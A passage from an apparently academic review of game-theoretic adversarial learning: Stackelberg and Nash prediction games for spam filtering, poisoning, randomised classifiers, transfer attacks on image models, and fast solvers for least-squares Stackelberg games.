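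Most of the game models took considerably longer to train than the ordinary filters. As the training set grew, the difference in training time increased and the difference in accuracy shrank. The linear-loss game was clearly the most efficient of the game models.

Brückner and Scheffer counted the edits the simulated senders made to the training mail in the logistic-loss game. The table gives the average number of words added and deleted per message at different values of ρ, the weight of the transformation cost.

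| ρ | Spam: added | Spam: deleted | Legitimate: added | Legitimate: deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.6 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1024 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At ρ = 4, the model's spammers change about 32 words per message and its honest senders about three. This difference is realistic, since few honest senders apart from newsletter publishers write with filters in mind, but it results from the logistic loss, which gives low-scoring senders little reason to edit. The table includes no data on how real spammers edit their messages.

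### Drift or response?

Zhou and colleagues report the 2011 result as showing that the logistic-loss game is more robust against adversarial attacks than the baselines, but the experiment included no attacks on any of its filters. Spammers in 2009 may well have had a filter in mind, but it was one that a provider was running at the time, not a classifier that two researchers trained on 400 old messages.

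Spam changes when spammers reword it to get past a filter, and also when one campaign replaces another. Brückner mentions that old spam may advertise watches and later spam drugs. A filter that relies heavily on the word "watch" does badly after either kind of change. The Stackelberg game favours spreading weight over many words, which helps with both. The better scores on later mail therefore show robustness to drift (change over time from any cause), but not how much of that change was a response to filtering.

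The strategic reading has some support. If the filters in use at the time also scored words, many evasions aimed at them would have worked on the experimental filters too, so some of the drift was probably a response to similar classifiers. Methods designed for drift also did poorly on the same collections. Brückner let the learner see new, unlabelled mail and tried four ways of giving more weight to the old messages that resembled it. None improved significantly on a filter without the weights, except on the mailing-list collection. However, he suggests that the weights didn't help because the topics had changed, which is also drift. If the old mail contains nothing like the new campaigns, reweighting it can't help.

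The choice of ρ is another reason for doubt. This parameter is supposed to reflect senders' costs, but Brückner and Scheffer chose it by cross-validation on the training sample, training on four fifths of the messages and checking on the rest. Nobody had altered any of those messages in response to the filter. When Brückner tried to tune ρ for the Nash filter on slightly newer mail, ρ had almost no effect on the F-measure on that mail, and he concluded that it is hard to estimate without labelled mail from after senders had changed their messages. A value chosen by cross-validation is probably better seen as a setting for how cautious the filter is than as an estimate of senders' costs. A useful comparison might have been logistic regression with a heavier penalty on its weights than cross-validation would pick, but the seven filters did not include it.

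### Later comparisons

Later tests of the 2011 model come from researchers proposing a rival to it or a new way of solving it. In 2024, Benfield and colleagues compared it with logistic regression and their own pessimistic model on 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and 3,185,845 real and fake Amazon reviews of phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. They trained on the oldest 2,000 items in each dataset and tested year by year. They measured performance with P4, a score that treats both classes alike and is zero for a filter that blocks everything.

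On email, their model beat the 2011 model in every year from 2003. On reviews, the 2011 model was ahead from 2004 to 2006 and behind from 2012 to 2014. The email result holds for at least one of seven settings of how much data the simulated adversary generates, but someone running a filter wouldn't know in advance which setting would work best.

Benfield and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 with features from the language model BERT. The 2011 model beat logistic regression in many of the yearly email tests but struggled to beat it on the reviews, perhaps because squared distance works poorly with such features.

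Both papers treat an ordinary classifier's decline over the years as a sign that adversaries are adapting. Logistic regression got steadily worse on email but declined less on reviews, from which the papers infer that fake reviewers may change their methods less than email spammers do. The same pattern would appear if the topics of email changed faster than the topics of phone reviews.

In *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025), Cao, Zeng and Zhang trained each classifier on one of four spam corpora and tested it on all four. Spammers could not respond to the filter in this design. The table shows the percentage of messages classified correctly by their implementation of the 2011 model, with logistic losses, and by ordinary logistic regression. The last two columns are averages over the three corpora not used for training.

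| Training corpus | Same corpus: game | Same corpus: logistic regression | Other corpora: game | Other corpora: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2006 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 78.9 | 66.8 |
| TREC 2007 | 97.7 | 95.7 | 69.9 | 44.9 |
| Enron-Spam | 94.9 | 95.6 | 70.8 | 63.2 |
| Ling-Spam | 91.9 | 91.4 | 66.6 | 39.9 |

The game-trained filter and logistic regression are nearly equal in accuracy on mail from the training corpus, but the game-trained filter is much more accurate on mail from other corpora. When both were trained on TREC 2007, it classified 70.1% of Ling-Spam correctly, compared with 17.3% for logistic regression. Ling-Spam is years older than TREC 2007, so its spammers cannot have been reacting to a filter trained on TREC 2007. Training with the game can evidently produce large gains even when spammers are not responding to the filter.

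Some of the gap may not be due to the game. Spam makes up 16.6% of Ling-Spam, so a filter that classifies only 17.3% of messages correctly is blocking almost everything. When logistic regression was trained on Ling-Spam, which is mostly legitimate, it let nearly all of TREC 2006 through. In both cases it mostly predicted the majority class of its training corpus. Cao and colleagues used logistic regression from a standard software library with default settings, which add a constant to every score, while their formula for the game has no such constant. The constant can determine how a message is classified when it contains few familiar words.

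In the closest test to filtering next year's mail, classifiers were trained on the TREC 2006 corpus and tested on TREC 2007. The Stackelberg classifier labeled 78.9% of the 2007 corpus correctly, compared with 88.5% for logistic regression. With hinge losses, the Stackelberg classifier scored 89.2% and the ordinary SVM 89.3%.

### A test that would tell them apart

To separate the effect of senders' responses from drift, an experimenter has to keep the date of the mail fixed and vary only whether senders respond. Brückner simulated this for the Nash filters. The learner and the senders each drew 400 messages from the same collection of old mail. The senders either left their messages unchanged or altered them according to the Nash equilibrium, and Brückner repeated this 100 times. These are the average F-measures for the two kinds of logistic regression.

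| Collection | Unaltered mail: ordinary | Unaltered mail: Nash | Altered mail: ordinary | Altered mail: Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Researchers' mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, preparing for a response from senders lowers the filter's performance by about 0.03 when none comes and raises it by 0.013 when one does. The Nash filter would therefore be worth using on that mail only if senders responded most of the time.

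The simulation favoured the Nash filter in one respect, because the senders had exactly the costs that the learner assumed. It also favoured ordinary logistic regression, because the senders computed their changes against a Nash filter and so none of the attacks were designed for logistic regression. A fair test of the Stackelberg model would compute a separate best response to each filter, on held-out mail from the same weeks, and then repeat the test with senders whose costs differ from the learner's assumptions.

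Even that would leave out real spammers. A provider could include them by using a filter to block spam on some of its mail domains and running a silent copy on others that scores mail but blocks nothing. Drift affects both copies, but spammers can probe only the one that blocks mail, so any extra decline in its performance measures their response. If anticipating spammers' responses works, this extra decline should be smaller for a game-trained filter than for an ordinary one. Spammers tend to send the same template everywhere, so some evasions would also reach the silent copy, and the comparison would understate spammers' response.

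## What changes if the adversary moves first, moves at the same time, or cannot see the model?

In the Stackelberg prediction game, the learner commits to a filter and the adversary sees it before acting. A different order of moves leads to a different filter, and the one-feature spam example shows by how much. A typical spam message starts at 0.5, the filter multiplies the message's value by a weight *w*, and the spammer's best response is to move the message to 0.5 − *w*/8. Suppose the learner's payoff is the message's final score minus a weight penalty of *w*²/16 (so λ is 1/8). If the learner took the spam's position *u* as fixed, its best weight would be 8*u*.

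| Who moves first | Weight | Spam moves to | Score | Learner's payoff | Spammer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner, expecting no response | 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Learner, anticipating the response | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Neither | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Spammer, anticipating the response | 1.33 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

When both sides move at the same time, each choice has to be the best response to the other, which happens only at *w* = 2 and *u* = 0.25. A learner that moves first chooses a lower weight, *w* = 1.33, and the spammer responds with *u* = 0.33. If *u* were fixed at 0.33, the learner would do better with *w* = 2.67, but the spammer would respond to that weight by changing *u*. The spammer also does better when the learner moves first, because the lower weight makes disguise less worthwhile.

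### Both sides move at once

In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, published two years before their Stackelberg model, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) studied the version in which the learner and the adversary choose simultaneously. The cost functions have the same form in both models. A learner can rely on a Nash equilibrium of this game only if there is exactly one, because it can't tell from the players' cost functions alone which of several equilibria the spammers have in mind.

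The 2009 paper gave conditions for a unique equilibrium, but its proof was wrong. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, report that Kanzow found the error in 2010. The proof uses a matrix that describes how each player's incentives shift as the two choices change. It writes this matrix as the sum of two others, shows that all the eigenvalues of both have positive real parts, and concludes that the sum has the property needed for uniqueness. But the sum of two such matrices can have a negative eigenvalue. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (4, 1) each have only the eigenvalue 1, but their sum has an eigenvalue of −2. The survey by Zhou and colleagues still gives the 2009 theorem without the correction.

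In the corrected version, at least one equilibrium exists if both losses are convex and smooth, both penalties are strongly convex (they curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), and each player chooses from a bounded, closed and convex set. Uniqueness takes more. The two players' losses must have the same curvature at every score, and the penalties must be strong enough to limit how sharply each side reacts to the other. (There is also a technical condition on how the cost of altering one message depends on the others, which the squared distance satisfies.)

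The logistic loss has the same curvature for both labels, so it qualifies. If all messages count equally, the condition on the penalties is then λρ ≥ 1, where λ is the learner's penalty on large weights and ρ is the spammer's penalty on altering messages. The hinge loss has no curvature at its corner, so Brückner and colleagues replaced it with a version with a piece of a cosine curve around the cut-off. They call the result the Nash support vector machine.

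These conditions guarantee uniqueness, but a game that violates them may still have only one equilibrium. In a test with samples of 400 emails, the solvers reached the same equilibrium from every random starting point when λρ was at least 1, and even when it was as low as 0.25. At much smaller values, some runs failed to converge or reached different equilibria.

Guaranteeing a unique equilibrium can also make the filter worse, because the game can end up resembling the real problem less closely. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) points out that satisfying the conditions for uniqueness means raising one or both penalties. A higher λ restricts the classifier. A higher ρ weakens the simulated spammer, so the learner trains against feeble attacks and draws a loose boundary around legitimate mail.

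On the four email collections that Brückner and Scheffer later used for the Stackelberg game, the Nash filters beat the ordinary filters on later mail. They also beat a worst-case model designed for spammers who delete up to 25 words per message. Against that model, Nash logistic regression won 22 comparisons and lost 4, and the Nash SVM won 24 and lost 3. Training was slow, and one of the two solvers took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

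In the simulation where senders alter their mail according to the equilibrium, the Nash SVM's average F-measure on the email provider's mail was 0.939 whether or not senders altered their messages, while the ordinary SVM's fell from 0.955 to 0.928 when they did. Using the Nash SVM therefore lowered the score by 0.016 when senders did not respond and raised it by 0.011 when they did. Nash logistic regression lowered the score by about twice as much in the first case and raised it by nearly the same amount in the second.

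The one-feature example also suggests why the Nash and Stackelberg filters nearly tied in the 2011 experiment. A Nash learner with λ = 1/8 chooses a weight of 2, but with λ = 1/4 it chooses 1.33, the same weight the Stackelberg learner chooses with λ = 1/8. Someone who tunes λ on data can therefore get much the same filter from either game. A single λ can't make all the thousands of weights in a real filter match, but tuning probably hides some of the difference between the two models.

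### The spammer commits first

A spammer could also be the leader, with the learner retraining in response. Zhou and colleagues describe two models of this kind. In the first, which two of them published with Chris Clifton in 2011, the adversary chooses how to transform its messages, and the learner then adjusts its classifier. The equilibrium depends on which features the classifier uses, because some are harder to fake than others. The researchers searched for it with simulated annealing, a randomised search method, and used the results to choose features. The second, from Liu and Chawla in 2010, is a maximin problem, in which the adversary picks the action that leaves it best off after the learner's best response. It requires only the adversary's payoff function, whereas the 2011 model assumes that each side knows the other's.

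A model in which the spammer moves first may still apply even though spammers don't announce their plans. A provider learns about a campaign by receiving it, when some of the damage is already done, but it can then collect a few thousand of the new messages and retrain while the campaign is still running.

A bigger problem is that the spammer cannot credibly commit to its move. In the last row of the table, the spammer moves its message to 0.17 so that the learner will choose a weight of 1.33. Once the learner has done so, the spammer can cut its cost from 0.67 to 0.56 by moving back to 0.33, its best position against that weight. A spammer can change a message template in minutes, so the learner has no reason to believe that the message will stay at 0.17. For a learner that keeps adding observed attacks to its training data and updating, Brückner and colleagues recommend a repeated simultaneous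 game instead.

Using the 2011 model to choose features is compatible with this objection. A provider that builds its filter around features that are hard to fake chooses them before the next campaign and can't easily reverse the decision. It therefore leads when it chooses the features, even if it sets the weights after the adversary moves.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning is the case where the adversary really does move first. The attacker plants examples in the training data, and the learner then trains on them. The attacker doesn't have to announce anything, and it can't easily take the examples back. The result is a bilevel problem with the roles reversed:

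choose the planted examples *P* to maximise the attacker's gain from the filter *ŵ*, where *ŵ* minimises the training loss on the old data together with *P*

Suppose a spam filter places its cut-off halfway between the average legitimate message and the average spam message in its training data. Its nine legitimate messages are at −0.5 and its spam averages 0.5, so the cut-off is 0 and the filter blocks a disguised message at 0.25. The attacker may be able to get mail labelled as legitimate, perhaps by reporting it as "not spam" from accounts it controls. One planted message at 5 then raises the legitimate average to 0.05 and the cut-off to 0.275, and the disguised message gets through. If no feature value can exceed 1, the attacker needs five planted messages instead of one. An attacker who knows the training rule can work this out in advance.

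The follower in this problem is the learner, which runs its usual training procedure without any strategy for handling tampered data. A learner designed to resist tampering might use medians instead of averages or limit how much any one account can contribute. It has to adopt such a rule before the planted messages arrive, so it becomes the leader again.

Poisoning requires some access to the training data or its labels. Zhou and colleagues consider this access harder to get than a chance to disguise a message, and report that researchers have studied evasion more than poisoning.

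### Why a fixed rule gives itself away

An adversary who can see a fixed classifier knows which inputs will pass. If a bank flags every transfer above 1,000 euros, a thief transfers 999. Lowering the limit to 900 inconveniences more honest customers and only reduces the thief's next transfer to 899. If the bank instead chooses its limit at random, no large transfer is certain to pass.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, worked out how to randomise. In their model, the learner observes a user who is an attacker with probability *p* and otherwise behaves according to a known distribution. Each pattern of behaviour has a reward for an attacker, who keeps the reward even if caught but then also incurs a penalty. The learner loses whatever the attacker gains, and false alarms add to its losses. Both sides choose at the same time,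 and both know all these quantities.

In this example, users can open a confidential file up to three times a day, and one user in three is a thief. A thief gains 1 from each opening and loses 4 if caught. The learner loses 4 for a false alarm. The table gives the assumed behaviour of the honest users and the resulting equilibrium.

| Openings | Honest users | Thieves | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
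| 0 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 50% |

The alarm rates make the thief indifferent between one, two and three openings, because one earns 1 for certain, two earn 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1, and three earn 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. To produce these rates, the learner sets the threshold at two openings a quarter of the time and at three another quarter, and raises no alarm the remaining half. In general, the probability of each threshold inside the learner's range is the extra reward at that point divided by the penalty for detection, which gives 1/4 here.

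The thieves' behaviour makes the learner indifferent in turn. There are two honest users for every thief, and a false alarm costs as much as a detection earns, so an alarm at a given number of openings breaks even when thieves are twice as likely as honest users to make that many. This holds at two and three openings. At one opening the ratio is lower, so an alarm would lose money. Dritsoula and colleagues show that, in general, the attacker copies the honest distribution, scaled up by a constant, over the most rewarding behaviours and avoids the less rewarding ones.

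Their main theorem is that the learner loses nothing by using only thresholds on the attacker's reward. If a more rewarding pattern were less likely to set off an alarm than a less rewarding one, no attacker would use the less rewarding one, and alarms on it would catch only honest users. With 20 possible patterns there are over a million classifiers but only 21 thresholds, so the result makes the game far easier to solve. It also implies that a classifier with a fixed boundary shape, such as the straight line of logistic regression, will be suboptimal whenever the attacker's rewards don't fit that shape.

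Randomising reduces the learner's loss in the file example. When the learner randomises, it loses 1 to theft and 0.8 to false alarms for every thief, or 1.8 in total. If it must use a fixed threshold that thieves can see, the best choice is to raise an alarm only at three openings. Thieves then open the file twice, and the learner loses 2.8.

The learner could even publish its probabilities, as long as it hides which threshold it draws each day. This game is not zero-sum, but Dritsoula and colleagues prove that it has the same best responses as a zero-sum game, and that the equilibrium strategy guarantees the learner its equilibrium payoff whatever the attacker does. A thief who knows the rates of 0%, 25% and 50% is no better off than one who has to guess them. But a thief who finds out each day's threshold can open the file two or three times without risk on most days.

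The designers of this model acknowledge that it fits spam poorly, because a blocked message earns the spammer nothing. They suggest malicious apps and fake news instead, where the attacker profits before anyone reacts. Spam is also difficult for randomised filters, because a spammer can send a million copies of a message. If the filter makes a new random decision on each copy, a 25% chance of passing lets about 250,000 through.

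Dritsoula and colleagues also simulated a learner that starts watching a second feature, the share of a user's network connections that fail. The learner's payoff rose while the attacker was unaware of the new feature. Once the attacker found out and adapted, the learner still did better than with one feature, but it lost most of the gain.

### Randomised filters under a direct attack

Rota Bulò and colleagues added randomness to the Nash prediction game. The learner chooses a bell-shaped distribution over classifier weights, the adversary chooses one over altered messages, and each minimises its expected loss.

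Their experiment attacks every filter it tests, unlike the 2011 spam experiment. The simulated attacker knows the classifier perfectly and makes the most damaging changes it can within a limit that rises step by step. In the spam test, the attacker adds or removes the words with the largest weights. The researchers set each filter to misclassify 1% of legitimate items and measured the share of attacks it caught. They compared their method with an ordinary SVM, the Nash SVM and the SVM for invariances, which is the worst-case method without randomness.

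The spam test used TREC 2007, with 1,000 words as features, 1,000 training emails and about 2,000 test emails. A second test used 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless PDF files, described by 114 structural keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing one might break the malicious code. With no attack, all four filters caught similar shares of the spam. As the attacks grew stronger, only the randomised filter and the SVM for invariances caught more spam than the ordinary SVM. The PDF results were similar, except that these two filters caught slightly fewer malicious files when there was no attack.

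On handwritten digits, the randomised filter was about as robust as the Nash SVM at telling 1 from 3, and about as robust as the SVM for invariances at telling 6 from 7.

The Nash SVM's poor performance on spam makes sense, because it assumes an opponent who chooses without seeing the filter, and this opponent saw everything. The randomised filter's success is harder to attribute to randomness, because the SVM for invariances has none and did about as well on spam and PDF files. Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the robustness of both filters on spam to more evenly spread weights, which force an attacker to change more words, but they leave open how this even spread relates to the use of probability distributions. They chose each filter's settings by how well it withstood this same kind of attack on separate validation data, so the results may overstate the robustness of all four methods.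 The comparison did not include the Stackelberg prediction game.

### Attacking a model that nobody can see

Researchers have tested whether hiding the whole model is safer than randomising. They study image classifiers using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, but enough that a model gets them wrong. An attacker who can't access the target model makes the altered images using a substitute model and hopes they transfer to the target.

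Bose, Gidel and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Games*, consider an attacker who can't even send the target a query. The attacker knows only what kind of model it is and has access to similar training data. It sets up a zero-sum game on its own computer between a generator that alters images and a classifier that learns to label them correctly anyway. By the end, the generator has trained against a strong defender of the same kind as the target. (The Stackelberg learner does something similar when it simulates a spammer it has never met.)

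They prove that this game has an equilibrium in which the altered images are the best possible attack on the hardest-to-fool classifier of that kind. The proof requires the set of classifiers to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two classifiers in the set is also in the set. Neural networks of a fixed design don't form a convex set, so the theorem is only a guide for them.

The best attack on a linear classifier shifts every feature by the maximum allowed amount, in the direction that pushes each class towards the other. That direction depends mainly on the data, and two models trained on similar data tend to rely on similar features, so an attack that works on one often works on the other.

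Experiments on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection support this. Bose and colleagues trained their generator against one network and tested it on five network designs, changing each colour value by at most about 3% of its range. The attack raised the share of images these networks misclassified from 7%–13% to 85%–98%. The best rival method, starting from the same network, reached 59%–65%.

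The target's own defences mattered much more than secrecy. A publicly available model that had undergone adversarial training (training on inputs altered to raise its loss) saw its error rate rise only from 12.9% to 21.6% under attack. Four other networks, trained on altered images made with other models, reached error rates of 41% to 52%.

### Does it hurt to say that a model is defended?

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much it helps an attacker to know whether the target model is defended. They ran nine transfer attacks against 163 image classifiers, some ordinary and some defended, meaning built to resist adversarial examples. They used 18 other models as substitutes for the targets. The attacks generally worked better when the substitute and the target were both defended or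 both ordinary.

The table shows the percentage of images that the targets misclassified under one of the attacks, on the large ImageNet collection.

| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary substitute | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended substitute | 34.84 | 36.41 |

A learner that must announce its choice does best with a defended model. The attacker then uses a defended substitute, and the error rate is 36.41%. If the learner keeps its choice secret, the equilibrium is mixed, with the learner using an ordinary model 21.5% of the time and the attacker using a defended substitute 94.7% of the time. Secrecy lowers the error rate by about a third of a percentage point, to 36.07%.

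Secrecy helped the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size depends heavily on the choice of substitute model. They used a moderately robust defended substitute, and switching to the least robust one changes the error rate of defended targets under this attack from 36.41% to 34.35%, a difference six times as large as the effect they measured.

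Their Stackelberg learner also has to announce a single model and can't randomise. As with the file thief, the loss comes from revealing which model is used each time. Since the game is zero-sum, a learner that announced it would use an ordinary model 21.5% of the time, but kept each draw secret, would get the same 36.07% as one that announced nothing.

Secrecy helps the learner so little here because the attacker can guess whether the model is defended. On CIFAR-10, defended models misclassify 12.28% of images without an attack. The same attack raises this to 15.68% when it uses an undefended substitute model, and to 29.47% when the substitute is defended. A learner that could make attackers believe it had no defence would therefore lower its error rate under attack by almost 14 percentage points. But attackers know that defending is usually the better choice, so in equilibrium they prepare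 for it. The study also covers only disclosure of whether the model is defended. It doesn't measure the effect of publishing the model's weights, which reveals far more.

### How much should a learner assume the adversary knows?

Brückner and colleagues themselves say that assuming a fully informed follower is usually a pessimistic approximation, since email providers and credit card companies don't publish their security measures. Rota Bulò and colleagues agree that the assumption may be too pessimistic. But an adversary can still learn about an unpublished model by sending test messages, as Lowd and Meek's attacker did, or by training a substitute on similar data.

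The assumption that the attacker sees the model before moving is reasonable for a filter that runs on the customer's own machine, where an attacker can buy a copy and test against it in private, or for an online filter that answers unlimited free queries and stays unchanged for weeks. It is too strong when each test risks losing something the attacker needs, for example when a declined purchase gets a stolen card cancelled, or when the learner replaces its model faster than anyone can probe it. It is wrong for a classifier that makes a fresh random draw for each decision, because the attacker may know the probabilities but not the outcome. A game that lets the attacker see the outcome leaves the learner no reason to randomise.

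A learner that doesn't know whether the adversary can see its model can compare the two possible mistakes. In the one-feature example, suppose the learner assumes that the spammer can see the filter and sets the weight to 1.33, but the spammer can't see it and plays the Nash equilibrium. The learner then earns 0.22 instead of the 0.25 it would have earned with a weight of 2, a loss of 0.03. If the learner assumes that the filter is hidden and chooses 2, but the spammer can see it, the learner earns 0.25 instead of 0.33, a loss of 0.08. In this example, it is therefore worse to underestimate what the spammer knows than to overestimate it.

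## Can the game be solved for large data sets and neural networks?

For linear models with squared losses, researchers can find the learner's best commitment in seconds, even with tens of thousands of features. For neural networks, the gradient methods described below guarantee at most a local solution, and only if the adversary's problem is well behaved.

### Why adding a follower makes the problem hard

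Ordinary linear optimisation is easy, but adding a follower can make it hard. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, cite a 1985 result by R. G. Jeroslow that these bilevel problems are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear. A fast method for solving all of them would also solve many other notoriously difficult search problems, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

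A small example shows why this is difficult. Suppose the leader picks a number *x* between 0 and 1, and the follower then picks the largest *v* that exceeds neither *x* nor 1 − *x*. This *v* is the smaller of the two numbers, so it is zero only when *x* is 0 or 1. If the leader's objective heavily penalizes any positive *v*, the leader must choose 0 or 1, even though its constraints allow any value in between. With thirty such numbers, the leader has over a billion combinations to choose from, and depending on the other terms in its objective, there may be no quick way to find the best one.

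The response in this example has a kink at *x* = 0.5, where it stops rising and starts to fall. Other responses jump from one value to another. For example, if the follower minimises *xv* with *v* between −1 and 1, it picks 1 when *x* is slightly negative and −1 when *x* is slightly positive. At zero the follower is indifferent, so the leader needs a rule for breaking ties, and the response has no derivative there for the leader to use.

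NP-hardness describes only the worst cases, so some families of games can still be easy to solve. The Stackelberg prediction game with squared losses (SPG-LS) is one example.

### A formula for the adversary's response

*Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh) introduced the SPG-LS for predicting numbers rather than classes. Each training example has features *x*, a true value *y* that the learner wants to predict, and a value *z* that the adversary wants the learner to predict. For instance, an insurer wants to predict a customer's medical bills, while the customer wants a lower prediction to get a cheaper quote.

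The learner commits to weights *w* and predicts *w*·*x*. The adversary sees the weights and replaces *x* with the features *u* that minimise

(*w*·*u* − *z*)² + γ‖*u* − *x*‖²

where γ sets how heavily the transformation cost counts. As in the 2011 game, the adversary gains nothing by moving at right angles to *w*, so *u* = *x* + τ*w* for some number τ. The new prediction is then *w*·*x* + τ‖*w*‖², and the transformation cost is γτ²‖*w*‖². Setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero gives

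τ = (*z* − *w*·*x*)/(γ + ‖*w*‖²)

Substituting this into the prediction, and writing α for ‖*w*‖²/γ, gives

prediction after the response = (*w*·*x* + α*z*)/(1 + α)

The result is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the adversary's target. Suppose there is one feature, with *w* = 1, γ = 1, *x* = 2 and *z* = 4. Then α is 1, and the adversary moves the prediction from 2 to 3. It stops halfway because at 4 the penalty for altering the feature would equal its original loss from the unwanted prediction. The table varies the example while keeping the honest prediction at 2 and the target at 4.

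| Weight | Feature | γ | α | Prediction after the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3.6 |

A higher γ protects the prediction and a larger weight exposes it, much as ρ and the weight did in the 2011 game.

With this formula, the learner no longer has to solve a second optimisation problem for the adversary. It chooses *w* to minimise the sum of squared differences between the formula's predictions and the true values. This single-level problem isn't convex. Suppose the true value in the example is 2, with *x* = 2 and γ = 1. A weight of about 0.62 predicts 1.24 before the adversary responds and exactly 2 afterwards. A weight of about −1.62 also gives exactly 2 after the response. At a weight of zero, between these two perfect solutions, the prediction is 0 and the squared error is 4. With many examples and features, a method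 that only moves downhill could get stuck in a valley whose lowest point isn't the best solution.

### From dozens of matrix problems to one sphere

Bishop and colleagues found the global optimum with a bisection search for the minimum error. The learner's error is a fraction whose numerator is a quadratic expression in *w* and α and whose denominator is (1 + α)². For any guess *q*, they test whether some choice of weights makes the numerator smaller than *q* times the denominator. If so, the minimum is below *q*, and otherwise it is at least *q*. The search starts between zero and the error from predicting zero for everyone, and each test halves the interval.

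The test is a non-convex problem because the weights and α must satisfy an equation. A theorem called the S-lemma makes it convex. Under mild conditions, a quadratic expression f is non-negative wherever another quadratic expression g is zero if and only if f plus some multiple of g is non-negative everywhere. The sum is non-negative everywhere when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the best values under such a condition is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can handle, though slowly when the matrix is large.

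In the tests in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the search needed about 30 of these programs. The paper shows that one is enough, because the solver can treat the guess *q* as a variable and maximise it. A change of coordinates then leaves the matrix with non-zero entries only on its diagonal and along one edge. This splits the matrix condition into separate short inequalities, one for each feature plus a few more, and gives a second-order cone program, which takes much less computation to solve. The change of coordinates requires a spectral decomposition, which finds all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix with one more row than there are features.

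On artificial data with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the original search took 7,496 seconds (about two hours), the single semidefinite program took 178 seconds, and the cone program took 0.37 seconds. The paper therefore reports a speed-up of more than 20,000 times, but this leaves out the spectral decomposition, which took another 0.41 seconds. With that included, the cone program method still takes less than a second, and the speed-up is about 9,700 times.

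The decomposition becomes the bottleneck as the number of features grows. The 2022 paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues avoids it with a change of variables. Their new variables are

*s* = 2*w*/(√γ(1 + α)) and *t* = (α − 1)/(α + 1)

The squares of all these numbers add up to 1, so every choice of weights corresponds to a point on a sphere. (Mapmakers know this correspondence between a flat plane and a sphere as stereographic projection.) The prediction after the adversary's response becomes

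*z*/2 + (*tz* + √γ *s*·*x*)/2

which has no fraction and no squared variables. The learner's problem is now ordinary least squares with one restriction, that the solution must lie on the sphere.

In the one-feature example, the sphere is a circle and the prediction is 2 + 2*t* + *s*. It equals the true value of 2 along the line *s* = −2*t*, which crosses the circle at two opposite points, corresponding to the weights found earlier, 0.62 and −1.62. The top of the circle, where *t* = 1, corresponds to an infinitely large weight, and the prediction there equals the adversary's target. The method has to assume that some finite choice of weights is optimal, since otherwise the best point could be the top.

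Mathematicians know a condition that identifies the global minimum in this kind of problem, even though a sphere isn't a convex set. The fastest solver that Wang and colleagues tried in 2022 only multiplies the data matrix by vectors, so it can skip every zero in the data. The table gives running times on artificial data with 15,000 examples and 30,000 features.

| Non-zero features per example | Cone program (seconds) | Sphere method (seconds) |
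|---|---|---|
| about 300 | 1,539 | 2.42 |
| about 30 | 1,082 | 0.24 |
| about 3 | 991 | 0.04 |

The last row has the largest speed-up, more than 26,000 times. If the features were words, each message in that row would contain about three different words. The first row is closer to a real email, and its speed-up is about 640 times. When every entry of the data is non-zero, the speed-up ranges from 11 to 61 times.

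In 2026, *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* added a splitting method for the sphere problem, which keeps two copies of the solution. The method updates one copy to reduce the squared error without regard to the sphere, keeps the other on the sphere, and uses a running correction to bring the two into agreement. Updating the first copy requires solving a system of linear equations whose matrix never changes, so the solver factorises the matrix once and reuses the result. Updating the second only requires rescaling a vector to length 1.

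The new splitting method is not clearly faster than the 2022 solver. With 15,000 examples, 30,000 features and about three non-zero features per example, the splitting method took 0.68 seconds and the 2022 solver took 1.35. But Wang and colleagues had reported 0.04 seconds for the 2022 solver on data of the same size and sparsity, on an older machine. On less sparse data, with about 300 non-zero features per example, the splitting method took 63 seconds and the 2022 solver took 6.5.

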